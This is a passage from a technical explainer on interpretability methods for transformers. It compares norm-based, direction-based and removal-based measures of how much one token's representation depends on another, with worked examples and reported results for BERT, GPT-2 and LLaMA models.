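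If a layer takes most of its output from the residual connection, disabling an attention head should often make little difference, as Kovaleva and colleagues found. This would also help explain why Brunner and colleagues could usually recover a token's identity from its hidden vector. But tokens differ in how much they take from their context. In the middle and upper layers of BERT, the ratio for mask tokens was 19% to 30%, compared with 15% to 20% overall. The gap in the sentence about Martha is a mask token, so an average over ordinary words will understate how much it takes from the words around it.

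*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* objects that the residual dominates the ratio, and that the vector it carries already mixes information from other tokens. If the vector at "Martha" absorbed information about "pictures" in lower layers, the ratio counts that information as original to "Martha".

The objection is right if the ratio is read as the share of context in a representation, but the ratio is still valid as a measure of what a single layer adds. The two quantities differ greatly. If each of twelve layers added 18.8% context and kept the rest, only about 8% of the final vector would have come directly from the token's own embedding through the residual path ($0.812^{12} \approx 0.08$). This calculation is rough, because lengths don't multiply from layer to layer as shares do, but it shows that BERT's layers can each preserve more than they mix while the model as a whole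 mixes a great deal.

A small contribution can still be important. The model's preference for "do" over "does" depends on a single direction in the final vector. A short vector from "pictures" may supply most of the final vector's component in that direction, while the long residual vector supplies almost none. So although the mixing ratio is a good reason to reject rollout's fixed equal weighting of attention and the residual, it is a poor guide to whether attention determined a particular prediction.

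### Scores for the whole model

The obvious next step is to put the corrected scores into rollout in place of raw attention weights. Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022), in *GlobEnc*, did so after carrying the calculation further up the layer. They kept the vectors $t_{i\leftarrow j}$, skipped the feed-forward block's own output, and applied the same exact split to the normalization that follows it:

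$$\tilde{x}_{i\leftarrow j} \approx \frac{t_{i\leftarrow j} - m(t_{i\leftarrow j})}{s\big(\mathrm{FFN}(z_i) + z_i\big)} \odot \gamma$$

Here $\gamma$ belongs to the second normalization. The feed-forward block affects the scores only through the standard deviation in the denominator, which is the same for every context token. The lengths of these vectors form one matrix per layer, and GlobEnc multiplies the matrices as rollout does. GlobEnc needs no constant for the residual connection because the vectors already include that connection.

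Modarressi and colleagues added the components one at a time and compared the scores with a gradient-based measure of each input token's importance. On a BERT model that classifies film-review sentences as positive or negative, standard rollout had a rank correlation of −0.24 with the gradients. Replacing the weights with norms, without any residual, gave 0.44, and adding the measured residual raised this to 0.73. Adding the first normalization lowered it to −0.21, but including both normalizations raised it to 0.77. On two other tasks, adding the first normalization also lowered the correlation to around zero, and including both again gave the closest agreement.

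So a more complete calculation can give worse agreement than a less complete one. Modarressi and colleagues found that each normalization in BERT has a few extreme values of $\gamma$, and that the two normalizations' extreme values tend to work in opposite directions. A score that stops between them measures vectors after the first normalization has distorted them but before the second has partly undone the distortion. The context-mixing ratio of 18.8% was calculated at this point. The ratio was 22.3% without the normalization, so the finding that layers add less context than rollout assumes doesn't depend on including it.

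Agreement with gradients is also a debatable standard. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* points out that gradient methods disagree considerably with one another. For Modarressi and colleagues, the main advantage of gradients was that they gave an independent comparison, and the main drawback was computing time. Computing a gradient-based map of how tokens influence one another within each layer took about two hours for 256 sentences, while all the weight-based and norm-based maps together took five seconds.

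Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, kept the split of the attention block and replaced the norm. Their method, ALTI, scores a context token by how close its vector comes to the block's output $z_i$:

$$d_{i,j} = \lVert z_i - t_{i\leftarrow j} \rVert_1, \qquad c_{i,j} = \frac{\max\left(0,\; \lVert z_i \rVert_1 - d_{i,j}\right)}{\sum_k \max\left(0,\; \lVert z_i \rVert_1 - d_{i,k}\right)}$$

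The subscript 1 stands for Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute differences across dimensions. A vector scores zero if it is at least as far from the output as the zero vector is. ALTI then multiplies the layers' matrices as rollout does.

Ferrando and colleagues give two reasons for the change. First, a vector's length doesn't show whether it points towards the output. In BERT's lower layers, the outputs for different tokens all point in similar directions, but the vectors that make them up point in almost any direction. Second, a few dimensions in these models have very large values, and the ordinary norm squares them. In the vector (10, 1, 1, 1), the first entry accounts for 97% of the squared length but only 77% of the Manhattan length.

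"Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer" tests ALTI by deleting the highest-scoring tokens from the input and measuring how far the probability of the predicted class falls. A larger fall indicates that the method found tokens the model relied on. With BERT on film-review sentences, the average fall was 0.317 for ALTI, 0.223 for the best gradient method, 0.174 for GlobEnc and 0.074 for standard rollout. The paper also tests keeping only the highest-scoring tokens, and ALTI preserved the prediction best. It beat or tied with every other method on all four datasets and all three models.

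GlobEnc thus agreed closely with gradients in one evaluation but did worse than gradients in the other, although both evaluations used the same kind of sentence. ALTI's advantage over GlobEnc can't be attributed to the distance measure alone, because ALTI also leaves out the second normalization, which GlobEnc includes. Both methods leave out the feed-forward block. Although both do better than rollout with raw weights, *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* reports that neither identifies cue words well in individual layers.

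ALTI's distance measure can also miss large contributions when vectors cancel. Suppose, in one dimension, that two tokens contribute 8 and −4, so the output is 4. The first vector is 4 away from the output and the second is 8 away. Neither is closer to the output than zero is, so both get a raw score of zero, even though the first is twice as long as the output. Such an extreme case is unlikely while a long residual vector dominates the sum, but strong cancellation between context tokens will distort the scores in the same way.

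### Feed-forward blocks

The scores so far leave out the feed-forward block, which contains about two-thirds of a layer's parameters. The block can change the proportions of the mixture it receives, for example by amplifying what came from "pictures" and suppressing what came from "Martha", but it can't bring in information from another token.

The exact split that works for attention and normalization fails for this block because the activation function $g$ in the middle isn't linear. In the original transformer, $g$ sets negative numbers to zero. If one token contributes 3 to a neuron and another contributes −2, the total is 1 and $g$ outputs 1. Applying $g$ to each contribution separately would give 3 and 0, which add up to 3 instead of 1.

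Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, get around this with integrated gradients. This method raises all the inputs together from zero to their actual values and adds up how much of the change in the output is due to each. The shares always sum to the output. Since the neuron responds only to the total of its inputs, the calculation has a simple solution. If token $j$ contributes $p_j$ to the neuron and the total is $S$, its share of the output is

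$$p_j \int_0^1 g'(\lambda S)\, d\lambda = p_j \, \frac{g(S)}{S}$$

The last step uses $g(0) = 0$, which holds for these activation functions. The neuron multiplies all the contributions by the same factor, so every token keeps its proportion of the total. In the example, the two tokens get 3 and −2. The proportions in the block's output can still change, because different neurons have different factors, and one token may contribute mainly to active neurons while another contributes mainly to inactive ones. Multiplying the scaled contributions by the block's second matrix and carrying them through the residual connection and normalization gives a score for the entire layer.

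The shares under this rule always add up to the output, but other rules are also reasonable. Suppose two tokens contribute 2 and −3 to a neuron. The total is −1, so the output is zero and both tokens get a share of zero. Without the second token, the output would have been 2, so that token switched the neuron off. Integrated gradients from zero assign that token zero, while a test that removed it would detect its effect. BERT's activation function is smoother, so the shares would shrink instead of becoming zero, but the two methods would still disagree.

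Kobayashi and colleagues applied the method to eleven masked language models, including BERT and RoBERTa, and to two small decoders, GPT-2 and OPT. They ranked all pairs of tokens by score before and after each component, and measured the change as 1 minus the rank correlation. The average change from feed-forward blocks was 0.21 in base BERT and 0.15 in GPT-2. The largest changes were in layer 3 and layers 9 to 11 in BERT, and in the lower layers in GPT-2. The pairs that the blocks amplified most were often fragments of one word or words that form a fixed expression. Amplification correlated only weakly (0.06 to 0.14) with how often the two tokens occur together in text.

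Most of the change didn't last to the end of the layer. In most layers, the residual vector that bypasses the feed-forward block was more than twice as long as the block's output, so adding it pulled the scores back towards their earlier values. Normalization then cancelled much of the remaining change. The block's output has very large values in a few dimensions, which $\gamma$ tends to shrink. When Kobayashi and colleagues ignored the 1% of dimensions with the lowest $\gamma$, the block's average effect fell by more than half in BERT, to 0.09, and almost disappeared in GPT-2, falling to 0.02.

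Scores such as GlobEnc and ALTI leave out the feed-forward block, but this does less damage to their ranking of token pairs than one would expect from the block's share of the parameters. The omission is riskier in BERT's layers 10 and 11 and in GPT-2's lower layers, where the cancellation was weaker and the blocks had some of their largest effects. The figures also describe the ranking of all pairs in a passage, so a block could leave nearly all of that ranking intact and still change whether "do" or "does" is more likely at one gap.

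### Which way the vectors point

A norm has no sign. Two long vectors that point in opposite directions can cancel almost completely, and both will still get high scores. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, replace the norm with a projection, which measures how far each vector extends in the direction of the attention output. With $\tilde{v}_j^h = v_j^h W_O^h$ for the projected value vector, the contribution weight of context token $j$ in head $h$ is

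$$c_{i,j}^h = \frac{\langle a_i,\; \alpha_{i,j}^h \tilde{v}_j^h \rangle}{\lVert a_i \rVert^2} = \alpha_{i,j}^h \cdot \frac{\lVert \tilde{v}_j^h \rVert}{\lVert a_i \rVert} \cdot \cos\left(a_i, \tilde{v}_j^h\right)$$

A token's contribution weight is the product of its attention weight, the length of its value vector relative to the output, and the cosine of the angle between the value vector and the output. The cosine is 1 when the two point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. A token with a negative contribution weight subtracts from the output. Contribution weights can be compared between heads because they sum to 1 across all tokens and heads, whereas attention weights sum to 1 within each head regardless of how much that head contributes to the output.

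To see how the scores differ, suppose the output at the gap is (6, 2), the sum of (4, 0) from the gap itself, (3, 1) from "pictures" and (−1, 1) from "Martha".

| Share of the output at the gap | gap | "pictures" | "Martha" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Closeness to the output (ALTI) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Projection (contribution weights) | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.10 |

Without the vector from "Martha", the output would be (7, 1), which is longer, and only the projection reflects that this vector shortens the output. However, a vector at a right angle to the output gets a contribution weight of zero, even though removing it would move the output by the vector's full length. The norm does capture this effect. Contribution weights account for direction, but they stop at the attention output and so leave out the residual connection, the normalizations and the feed-forward block.

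Cunningham and Muça Cirone measured how much each factor matters in LLaMA-3.1-8B, a decoder with about 8 billion parameters. They fitted straight lines to predict the contribution weights from one factor or the product of two, and calculated $R^2$, the share of the variance each line explains. They separated the first token, usually an attention sink, from the rest.

| Predictor | All tokens | First token | Other tokens |
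|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.055 | 0.079 | 0.449 |
| Attention weight × relative length | 0.489 | 0.157 | 0.579 |
| Attention weight × cosine | 0.305 | 0.611 | 0.834 |
| Relative length × cosine | 0.020 | 0.725 | 0.021 |

Attention weights alone explain almost none of the variance when the first token is included, and less than half when it is excluded. Adding the cosine raises the share explained for the other tokens to 0.834. The first token received 71% of the attention on average but accounted for only 14% of the contribution. A second dataset, of mathematics problems, gave similar figures.

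The regression predicts contribution weights from the factors that define them, so it measures how far attention weights depart from contribution weights, but not whether contribution weights are the better measure of what the model uses. Whether length or direction helps more also depends on how the tokens are grouped. When the first token and the other tokens are fitted separately, adding the cosine helps more than adding the length in both groups. When one line fits all the tokens together, adding the length helps more, because it corrects for the first token's short value vector.

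The evidence that contribution weights are better comes from removal tests. Cunningham and Muça Cirone used four decoders with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Mistral-7B, LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B. In every head, they averaged each token's scores over all later target tokens, ignoring the sign. They then set the projected value vectors of the highest-scoring tokens to zero in each layer in turn, so that the effects carried through to the layers above. They measured how much worse the model predicted the text, then repeated the test with the lowest-scoring tokens. If the scores are good, prediction should get much worse when the highest-scoring tokens' vectors are zeroed and only slightly worse when the lowest-scoring tokens' vectors are.

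On the mathematics problems, contribution weights did better than raw attention and two norm-based scores in all four models and at every removal rate. Raw attention did worst, multiplying by the length helped, and adding the direction helped most. The order was much the same on ordinary web text, with a partial exception for DeepSeek-7B when the highest-scoring tokens were removed. When Cunningham and Muça Cirone ranked tokens across the whole model instead of within each layer, the lead of contribution weights narrowed and the results became less stable.

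They also removed the lowest-scoring tokens while LLaMA-3.1-8B worked on four benchmarks: MMLU (exam questions), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), Winogrande (ambiguous pronouns) and Lambada (predicting a missing last word). The model kept its original accuracy at higher removal rates when they scored tokens by contribution weights than when they used the other scores. This is useful for someone who wants to discard tokens to save computation.

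For all these results, Cunningham and Muça Cirone protected attention sinks from removal, identifying them by their similarity to the token that marks the start of the text. They reasoned that sinks carry no meaning and that deleting them would unfairly disadvantage attention-based scores. When they allowed sinks to be removed in a separate test, removing the tokens with the highest attention made the models collapse at once. Using contribution weights, which rank sinks lower, led to a smoother decline.

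Cunningham and Muça Cirone treat the collapse as a sign that attention weights wrongly rank sinks as important. But under the test's scoring rule, a ranking is better if removing its top tokens causes a larger loss, and attention caused the larger loss here. They also found that predictions get worse as the first token's value vector shrinks, which suggests that the models need it for something. The results support contribution weights as a ranking of the tokens that carry content. Sinks may still be important if "important" means keeping the model working rather than carrying content, but leaving them out of the main tests assumes the content meaning from the start.

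The averaging also combines a token's contributions to every later token into one score per head, so the tests show which tokens matter to the text as a whole. They don't show whether the gap depends on "pictures" more than on "Martha", which is the kind of comparison that contribution weights for single pairs are meant to support.

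## Removing a token's information and measuring the change

Cunningham and Muça Cirone used a removal test to check their scores, but this kind of test can also measure dependence directly. Researchers remove a token's information and use the size of the resulting change as the measure.

### Why removal is a direct test

If the gap depends on "pictures" in the sense that the model would have computed something else there without that word, attention weights and norms can't establish the dependence on their own. Using them to predict a run without "pictures" requires an assumption about how the rest of the model would respond. Removing the word's information and running the model again tests that response directly.

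Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) point out in *Explaining by Removing* that people also reason about causes this way. Psychologists use the term "subtractive counterfactual" for imagining that an event had not happened and asking whether the outcome would have been the same. Philosophers know the idea as John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases alike in every respect but one. Such pairs are hard to find in the world, but anyone with a copy of a transformer can produce them by running it twice with the same weights and changing one thing.

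Removal also avoids having to divide each component's output among the tokens. The altered vectors pass through the normalizations and feed-forward blocks, so the measured change includes effects that integrated gradients can miss, such as one token switching off a neuron that another would have switched on. Comparing the model's predictions before and after removal also excludes contributions that later layers discard. The resulting score is easier to interpret than a norm because it can be expressed as a change in probability, such as a fall from 0.9 to 0.4 for "do".

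The runs with and without a token's information are hard to keep the same in every other respect. A transformer must have an input at every position, and a change at one position soon spreads to others. Removal methods therefore differ mainly in what they hold fixed.

### From image patches to words

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) covered one part of an image after another with a grey square and monitored a classifier's output to find out whether the classifier was recognizing the object or relying on the object's surroundings. If the score for "dog" falls when the square covers the dog but not when it covers the grass, the classifier is relying on the dog. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) applied the idea to language, where researchers can erase words instead of patches.

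In 2020, Covert and colleagues listed 26 removal-based methods. They describe each method by three choices: how it removes a feature (here, a token), which model behaviour it examines, and how it summarizes the effects. The grey-square test replaces pixels with a default value, examines the classifier's output, and removes one region at a time.

For the first choice, some methods fill the hole with zeros or a default value. Others average the model's output over everything that could plausibly have been there:

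$$F(x_S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

Here $f$ is the model and $x_S$ is the part of the input that stays. To remove "pictures" in this way, a researcher would run the model with "picture", "letters", "memory" and so on in its place, then average the predictions, weighting each by how likely its word is in that sentence. Covert and colleagues argue that this is the only approach consistent with the standard axioms of probability. If the model is also optimal, the results measure how much information each feature carries about the answer.

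However, they warn that a feature can then appear important even if the model never uses it, because it is informative about features the model does use. They suggest that other ways of removing features may suit people who want to know how the model calculates its predictions. That is the aim here, so averaging over plausible words isn't automatically better than a simpler replacement. The choice depends on the question, and zeros or unknown tokens aren't necessarily harmless.

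The third choice matters when tokens are redundant, as in "Both pictures ___", where removing one word at a time may give each word a score of zero. The Shapley value, the most common summary among the 26 methods, averages a token's effect over different sets of other tokens present. "Pictures" has no effect when "both" is present and a full effect when "both" is missing, so each word gets half the credit. But the number of possible sets doubles with every token and passes a million at 20 tokens. The four interventions below avoid computing over all these sets by removing one token, or one chosen group, at a time, so none of them solves the redundancy problem.

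### Blanking out a word at the input

Blank-out replaces a context token with an unknown or mask token and runs the whole model again. Abnar and Zuidema used it as a standard for judging attention-based scores, and so did *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, which defines the score of token $j$ as

$$b_j = p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x^{\neg j})$$

where $y$ is the correct verb and $x^{\neg j}$ is the input with an unknown token in position $j$. The probabilities cover only the correct verb and one incorrect alternative, so the score isolates the grammar.

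One of the paper's examples is "The pictures of some hat ___ scaring Marcus", in which a fine-tuned BERT chose between "were" and "is". Blanking out "pictures" lowered the probability of "were" by 0.99. If this had only removed the evidence for choosing between the verbs, each would have had a probability of about 0.5, and "were" would have fallen by no more than about 0.5. Instead, the model switched almost completely to "is", probably because "hat" was now the only noun before the verb. A blank-out score therefore depends on the remaining words as well as the removed one.

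Blank-out is still in use. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) measures the change in the logit of the token that the model originally predicted:

$$b_j(x) = \left| z_{y(x)}(x) - z_{y(x)}(x^{(-j)}) \right|$$

Because the scores use absolute values, a token that worked against the prediction scores as high as one that supported it equally strongly. The paper then averages the scores over many texts, so they show how much each position matters, whatever word is there. Across ten models, the resulting blank-out profiles were close to those from gradients, with a mean distance of 0.06. Their mean distance from rollout based on attention alone was 0.64. Two methods can agree on positions but still disagree on the words of a single sentence, because averaging cancels many of the differences between texts.

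Blank-out replaces "pictures" but keeps its position and the other input tokens, so the model still receives a vector for a second word. The new token has its own query, key and value vectors, which change the attention weights and then the vectors at other positions. The score combines all the routes by which "pictures" could affect the verb, including the route through "Martha". Blank-out is therefore suitable for measuring dependence in the model as a whole, but it can't show which layer or route was responsible.

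### Masking in two steps

In the sentence about Martha, the target is already hidden. Blank-out is less reliable for a visible word such as "disgust", because the vector at that position contains a lot of information about "disgust" itself. Hiding "Anne" may therefore barely change the vector, even if BERT would have relied on "Anne" to predict the verb if the verb were hidden.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbed Masking*, therefore mask the target first. They run BERT with only target token $i$ masked, then run it again with both $i$ and context token $j$ masked, and compare the final vectors at position $i$:

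$$f(x_i, x_j) = d\Big(H(x \setminus \{x_i\})_i,\; H(x \setminus \{x_i, x_j\})_i\Big)$$

Here $H(\cdot)_i$ is the vector at position $i$, and $d$ is either the Euclidean distance between the two vectors or the drop in the original word's probability. Doing this for every pair of words produces a matrix with one row per target word and one column per context word. The matrix need not be symmetric, because "disgust" may help BERT predict "Anne" more than "Anne" helps it predict "disgust".

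If BERT's vocabulary splits a word into several tokens, Wu and colleagues mask all of them together, because any left unmasked would reveal the word. They also extend the method to phrases and clauses by masking a whole span at once and averaging the vectors inside it.

In a sentence containing the words "social media transitions on Capitol Hill", the effect between "media" and "transitions" was much greater than that between "on" and "transitions". Distance can't explain the difference, because "media" and "on" are both next to "transitions". The result matches the grammar, in which "media" and "transitions" are more closely connected.

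Earlier studies usually trained a small additional network, called a probe, to extract grammar from BERT's vectors. When a probe succeeds, the knowledge may be in BERT, or the probe may have learned the task itself. To avoid this ambiguity, Wu and colleagues measured the effect of removing a token's information, which requires no extra parameters to train. They used a standard algorithm to turn each matrix into a tree that links every word to its grammatical head, the word it depends on in the sentence.

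On a set of 1,000 English sentences, the trees assigned the correct head to 41.7% of words. Always choosing the next word as the head gave 35.0%, and applying the same method to a BERT with random weights gave 10.2%. Comparing the runs by the fall in probability instead of Euclidean distance lowered accuracy to 34.1%, slightly below the next-word rule. This makes sense, because a context word can change much of what BERT represents at the gap without changing the probability of one particular word.

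The trees show that BERT has learned some grammar, although the modest lead over the next-word rule suggests that it is mostly the simple, local kind. They are weaker evidence that the matrix measures dependence correctly, because a mismatch with the annotated trees can come from the annotation, the model or the measure, and the accuracy figure doesn't separate these. For example, the method made "on" the head of "on Sunday", while the annotators had chosen "Sunday". Wu and colleagues point out that another grammatical convention also makes "on" the head.

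### Value Zeroing inside a layer

Both methods so far change the input, so they can't isolate what happens in one layer. Deleting the vector $x_j$ on its way into a layer instead would remove the token's content but also change the attention weights, because the layer computes the query, key and value vectors of token $j$ from $x_j$. Changing the key changes the score that other tokens give to $j$, and the softmax then changes the weights they give to every other token. The gap would lose the content of "pictures" and also take different amounts from "Martha" and "not", so the difference between the two runs would combine both effects.

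*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* proposes Value Zeroing as a solution. It removes only the value vectors and leaves the queries and keys as they were. "Pictures" continues to attract the same attention but contributes nothing in return. For one layer, the algorithm is:

1. Run the model normally, and save the layer's input vectors, attention weights and output vectors $\tilde{x}_i$.
2. Choose a context token $j$ and set its value vector to zero in every head.
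3. Recompute the layer with the saved attention weights and inputs. This produces an altered output $\tilde{x}_i^{\neg j}$ for each target token $i$.
4. Calculate the cosine distance between the altered and original outputs:

$$C_{i,j} = 1 - \cos\left(\tilde{x}_i^{\neg j},\, \tilde{x}_i\right)$$

5. Restore the value vectors and repeat for the next context token.

Each pass through steps 2 to 4 fills one column of a matrix. The row for the gap contains the scores of all its context tokens, which the paper rescales to sum to 1 before comparing methods. Every layer starts from its original inputs, so changes don't carry over from one layer to the next.

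The relationship to the norm score is close. Let $u_{i\leftarrow j}$ again be the vector that token $j$ contributes to target $i$ through attention, and let $G$ stand for everything that follows in the layer: the first normalization, the feed-forward block with its residual connection, and the second normalization. Then

$$\tilde{x}_i = G(x_i + a_i), \qquad \tilde{x}_i^{\neg j} = G(x_i + a_i - u_{i\leftarrow j})$$

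The norm score is the length of $u_{i\leftarrow j}$. Value Zeroing subtracts this vector and measures the effect after $G$, so its score includes the feed-forward block without any rule for dividing the block's output among the tokens. In Value Zeroing, the normalizations also recalculate their means and standard deviations for the altered vector, whereas the exact split that Kobayashi and colleagues use keeps the original standard deviation.

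The residual connection stays in place throughout, so when $i$ and $j$ are the same token, the score measures only what the token takes from itself through attention, not how much of its old vector it keeps through the residual path. The resulting matrix describes mixing in one layer well, but the paper combines the layers' matrices with rollout to get whole-model scores. Those scores therefore depend on rollout's assumptions about the residual path, even though each matrix comes from an intervention.

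### Attention knockout

Attention knockout stops a chosen target position from attending to a chosen context position. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) uses it to study how decoders complete statements such as "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". The method sets the score between the two positions to minus infinity in every head before the softmax, so the context token gets a weight of zero. Decoders normally hide later tokens in the same way.

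The softmax still makes the remaining weights sum to 1. If the blocked token $j$ had a weight of $\alpha_{i,j}$, each of the others grows by the same factor:

$$\alpha'_{i,m} = \frac{\alpha_{i,m}}{1 - \alpha_{i,j}} \qquad (m \neq j)$$

Knocking out a token with an attention weight of 0.1 increases the other weights by about 11%, while knocking out one with a weight of 0.9 makes them ten times as large. Geva and colleagues describe Value Zeroing as having effectively the same blocking effect. This is true in that both methods keep the blocked token's content from reaching the target. But knockout redistributes the blocked token's weight among the other tokens, whereas Value Zeroing leaves their weights unchanged, so they sum to less than 1. Setting the blocked token's weight to zero after the softmax, without rescaling the others, would have the same effect on the target within a layer as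 Value Zeroing.

Geva and colleagues also let the effects carry through to the prediction. They blocked several neighbouring layers at once because information can reach the target in an earlier layer than the blocked one. They blocked nine layers at a time in a 48-layer GPT-2 and five in the 28-layer GPT-J. They tested each model on about 1,200 statements that it had completed correctly.

Blocking the last position from attending to the subject ("Beats Music") reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%, with the largest effect in the middle and upper layers. Blocking its attention to the other words reduced the probability by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. The models seem to collect information about the relation ("is owned by") at the last position first and about the subject later, an order that a single blank-out score for each word could not show.

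The effect grows as the window covers more layers. In GPT-2, blocking the words that express the relation had no significant effect with a window of one layer, and wider windows caused larger falls. Several layers may transfer the same information, in which case the model can do without any one of them.

Knocking out one position at these depths also removes information about more than one word. When Geva and colleagues blocked all subject positions except the last, GPT-2 usually still made the same prediction. When they left a different subject position open and blocked the last one, the probability typically fell by 50% to 100%. By the time the model uses the subject, the last subject position holds information about the whole name, so the score for "Music" partly measures the effect of removing information about "Beats".

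Blocking the first position in the text also had a large effect, whichever token was there. When Geva and colleagues left that position unblocked, the largest fall in probability from blocking the subject was 40% instead of 60%. They attribute the first position's effect to a positional bias in GPT-like models. Renormalization may also contribute. The first token is usually an attention sink, and blocking one with a weight of 57%, the average in small GPT-2, would make all the other weights 2.3 times as large. Part of the fall in probability could then come from the larger weights on the other tokens rather than from losing the first one.

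The term "knockout" can also mean disabling whole components. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) blocks the output of entire attention or feed-forward modules, and reports that early attention modules contribute more than feed-forward modules to recalling facts at the last subject token in Qwen-based models. Such tests show which parts of a model matter, but not how much one token depends on another.

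| Intervention | What it removes | What it keeps from the normal run | What it compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank-out | A context token at the input | The other input tokens | The prediction |
| Perturbed Masking | A context token at the input, with the target already masked | The other input tokens | The target's final vector, or the probability of the original word |
| Value Zeroing | A context token's value vectors in one layer | The layer's inputs, queries, keys and attention weights | The target's vector after that layer |
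| Attention knockout | A target's access to a context position, usually over several layers | The input, and the proportions among the other weights in the first blocked layer | The prediction |

### One layer, several rankings

A small example shows how much these choices can change the result. The layer has one attention head and no normalization or feed-forward block. The target's residual vector is (1, 0), and the target attends to three context tokens, A, B and C.

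| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Value vector | (0.1, 0) | (0, 2) | (6, 0) |
| Weighted value vector | (0.07, 0) | (0, 0.4) | (0.6, 0) |
| Norm of the weighted vector | 0.07 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Output after zeroing the value | (1.60, 0.4) | (1.67, 0) | (1.07, 0.4) |
| Cosine distance after zeroing | 0.00005 | 0.0275 | 0.0075 |

The original output is the residual plus the three weighted vectors, or (1.67, 0.4). Ranking the tokens by attention weight alone gives A, B, C, because the weights don't reflect the value vectors. A receives most of the attention but has a very short value vector, as an attention sink would. The norm includes the value vectors, and ranking by it reverses the order to C, B, A. C has the smallest weight, but its value vector is 60 times as long as A's.

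Value Zeroing ranks the tokens B, C, A. C's contribution points along the first axis, as the residual vector does, so it mostly makes the output longer. B supplies everything along the second axis, so removing B turns the output by about 13 degrees, onto the first axis. Removing C turns it by only 7 degrees, in the other direction, because B's contribution then makes up a larger part of a shorter vector. Removing A turns it by about half a degree.

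Cosine distance measures only this change in direction and ignores changes in length. If B's value vector were zero, removing C would shorten the output by more than a third, from (1.67, 0) to (1.07, 0), but C would still score zero. With Euclidean distance, the scores after zeroing would be 0.07, 0.4 and 0.6, the same as the norms. B comes first in this example because of the distance measure, not because removal always favours it.

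The choice of distance measure probably matters less in BERT. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* repeated its tests on cue words with Euclidean distance and with a distance based on rank correlation, and found the same pattern. BERT's layers end with a normalization that brings the output vectors to similar lengths, so cosine distance loses little by ignoring length. In newer models that normalize before each block, the length of a layer's output can vary freely. A longer output vector reduces the relative effect of what later layers add, and cosine distance would miss this.

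Renormalization gives another order. Blocking A redistributes its weight of 0.7 to B and C, whose weights rise from 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.67 and 0.33. The output becomes (3, 1.33), much further from the original than after zeroing A's value. Measured by cosine distance, the knockout scores in this layer are 0.0167 for A, 0.0275 for B and 0.0122 for C. A moves from last place to second, although its own content is as negligible as before, because its large weight had been keeping the contributions of B and C small. Whether this effect counts as the target depending on A is a matter of definition. Knockout includes it, while Value Zeroing is designed to exclude it.

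### What each intervention costs

Reading attention takes one run of the model. Removing token information takes more runs, and the number varies widely between methods. The counts below are for $n$ tokens and $L$ layers, and exclude the initial normal run that some methods need.

| Measurement | Computations | With 128 tokens and 12 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Blank-out, one prediction | $n$ runs | 128 runs |
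| Value Zeroing, all pairs in every layer | $nL$ single layers | 1,536 layers, equal to 128 runs |
| Attention knockout, one target, with a window around each layer | $nL$ runs | 1,536 runs |
| Perturbed Masking, all pairs | $n(n+1)/2$ runs | 8,256 runs |

Perturbed Masking needs a run for each masked target and another for each pair. One run with both "disgust" and "Anne" masked can be used to measure the effect of each word on the other, which halves the number of paired runs. The total still grows with the square of the text's length, so a text twice as long needs about four times as many runs, and each run is slower. According to *AtMan*, LIME and SHAP need far more runs.

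Value Zeroing takes little compute because it recomputes one layer at a time and reuses the attention weights. For a single target, it takes even less because it recomputes only the vector at that position. With 128 context tokens and 12 layers, that is 1,536 vectors, as many as in one normal run. But this shortcut doesn't provide a whole-model score, because rollout also needs the rows for the other tokens in the lower layers.

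Knockout has a similar shortcut in a decoder when the target is the last position. Earlier tokens can't attend to that position, so blocking its attention to them doesn't change the vectors at any other position. A program can therefore store the keys and values of the earlier tokens and recompute only the last position, which takes much less computation than a full run.

Researchers can also save computation by removing tokens in groups. Geva and colleagues blocked the subject, the other words and the last position as three groups. They did this in a window around each of GPT-2's 48 layers, which took 144 altered runs per statement, or about 174,000 for the 1,209 statements. Blocking every token separately would have taken several times as many runs for statements of ten tokens or more. Grouping loses detail, though, because a score for the whole subject doesn't show how much each of its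 words contributed.

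## Tests on sentences where the decisive word is known

The measures described so far rank tokens differently, and comparing them with one another can't show which ranking is right, because nobody can directly observe a trained transformer's true dependencies. Several earlier studies used gradients as the standard, but gradient methods also disagree with one another. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* proposes a different standard, based on sentences in which only one word provides the relevant grammatical cue.

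In the sentence about Martha, only "pictures" shows that the missing verb is "do" and not "does". A model that fills nearly all such gaps correctly must be getting the grammatical number from the cue word, so a good measure should give that word a high score. This test is better than judging whether scores look sensible, because the model's accuracy is evidence that it has the information. But the test assumes that an accurate model uses the cue word, and that it does so in the layers and at the positions covered by the measure.

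### Agreement in English sentences

The sentences come from BLiMP, a benchmark of nearly identical English sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical. The paper uses five sets that language models handle well, covering three kinds of agreement.

| Agreement between | Example | Right word | Wrong word | Cue word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronoun and the noun it refers to | Many teenagers were helping ___. | themselves | herself | teenagers |
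| Determiner and noun | Jeffrey has not passed ___ museums. | these | this | museums |
| Determiner and noun, with an adjective | Sara noticed ___ white hospitals. | these | this | hospitals |
| Subject and verb, with another noun between | The pictures of Martha ___ not disgust Anne. | do | does | pictures |
| Subject and verb | Kristen ___ fixed this chair. | has | have | Kristen |

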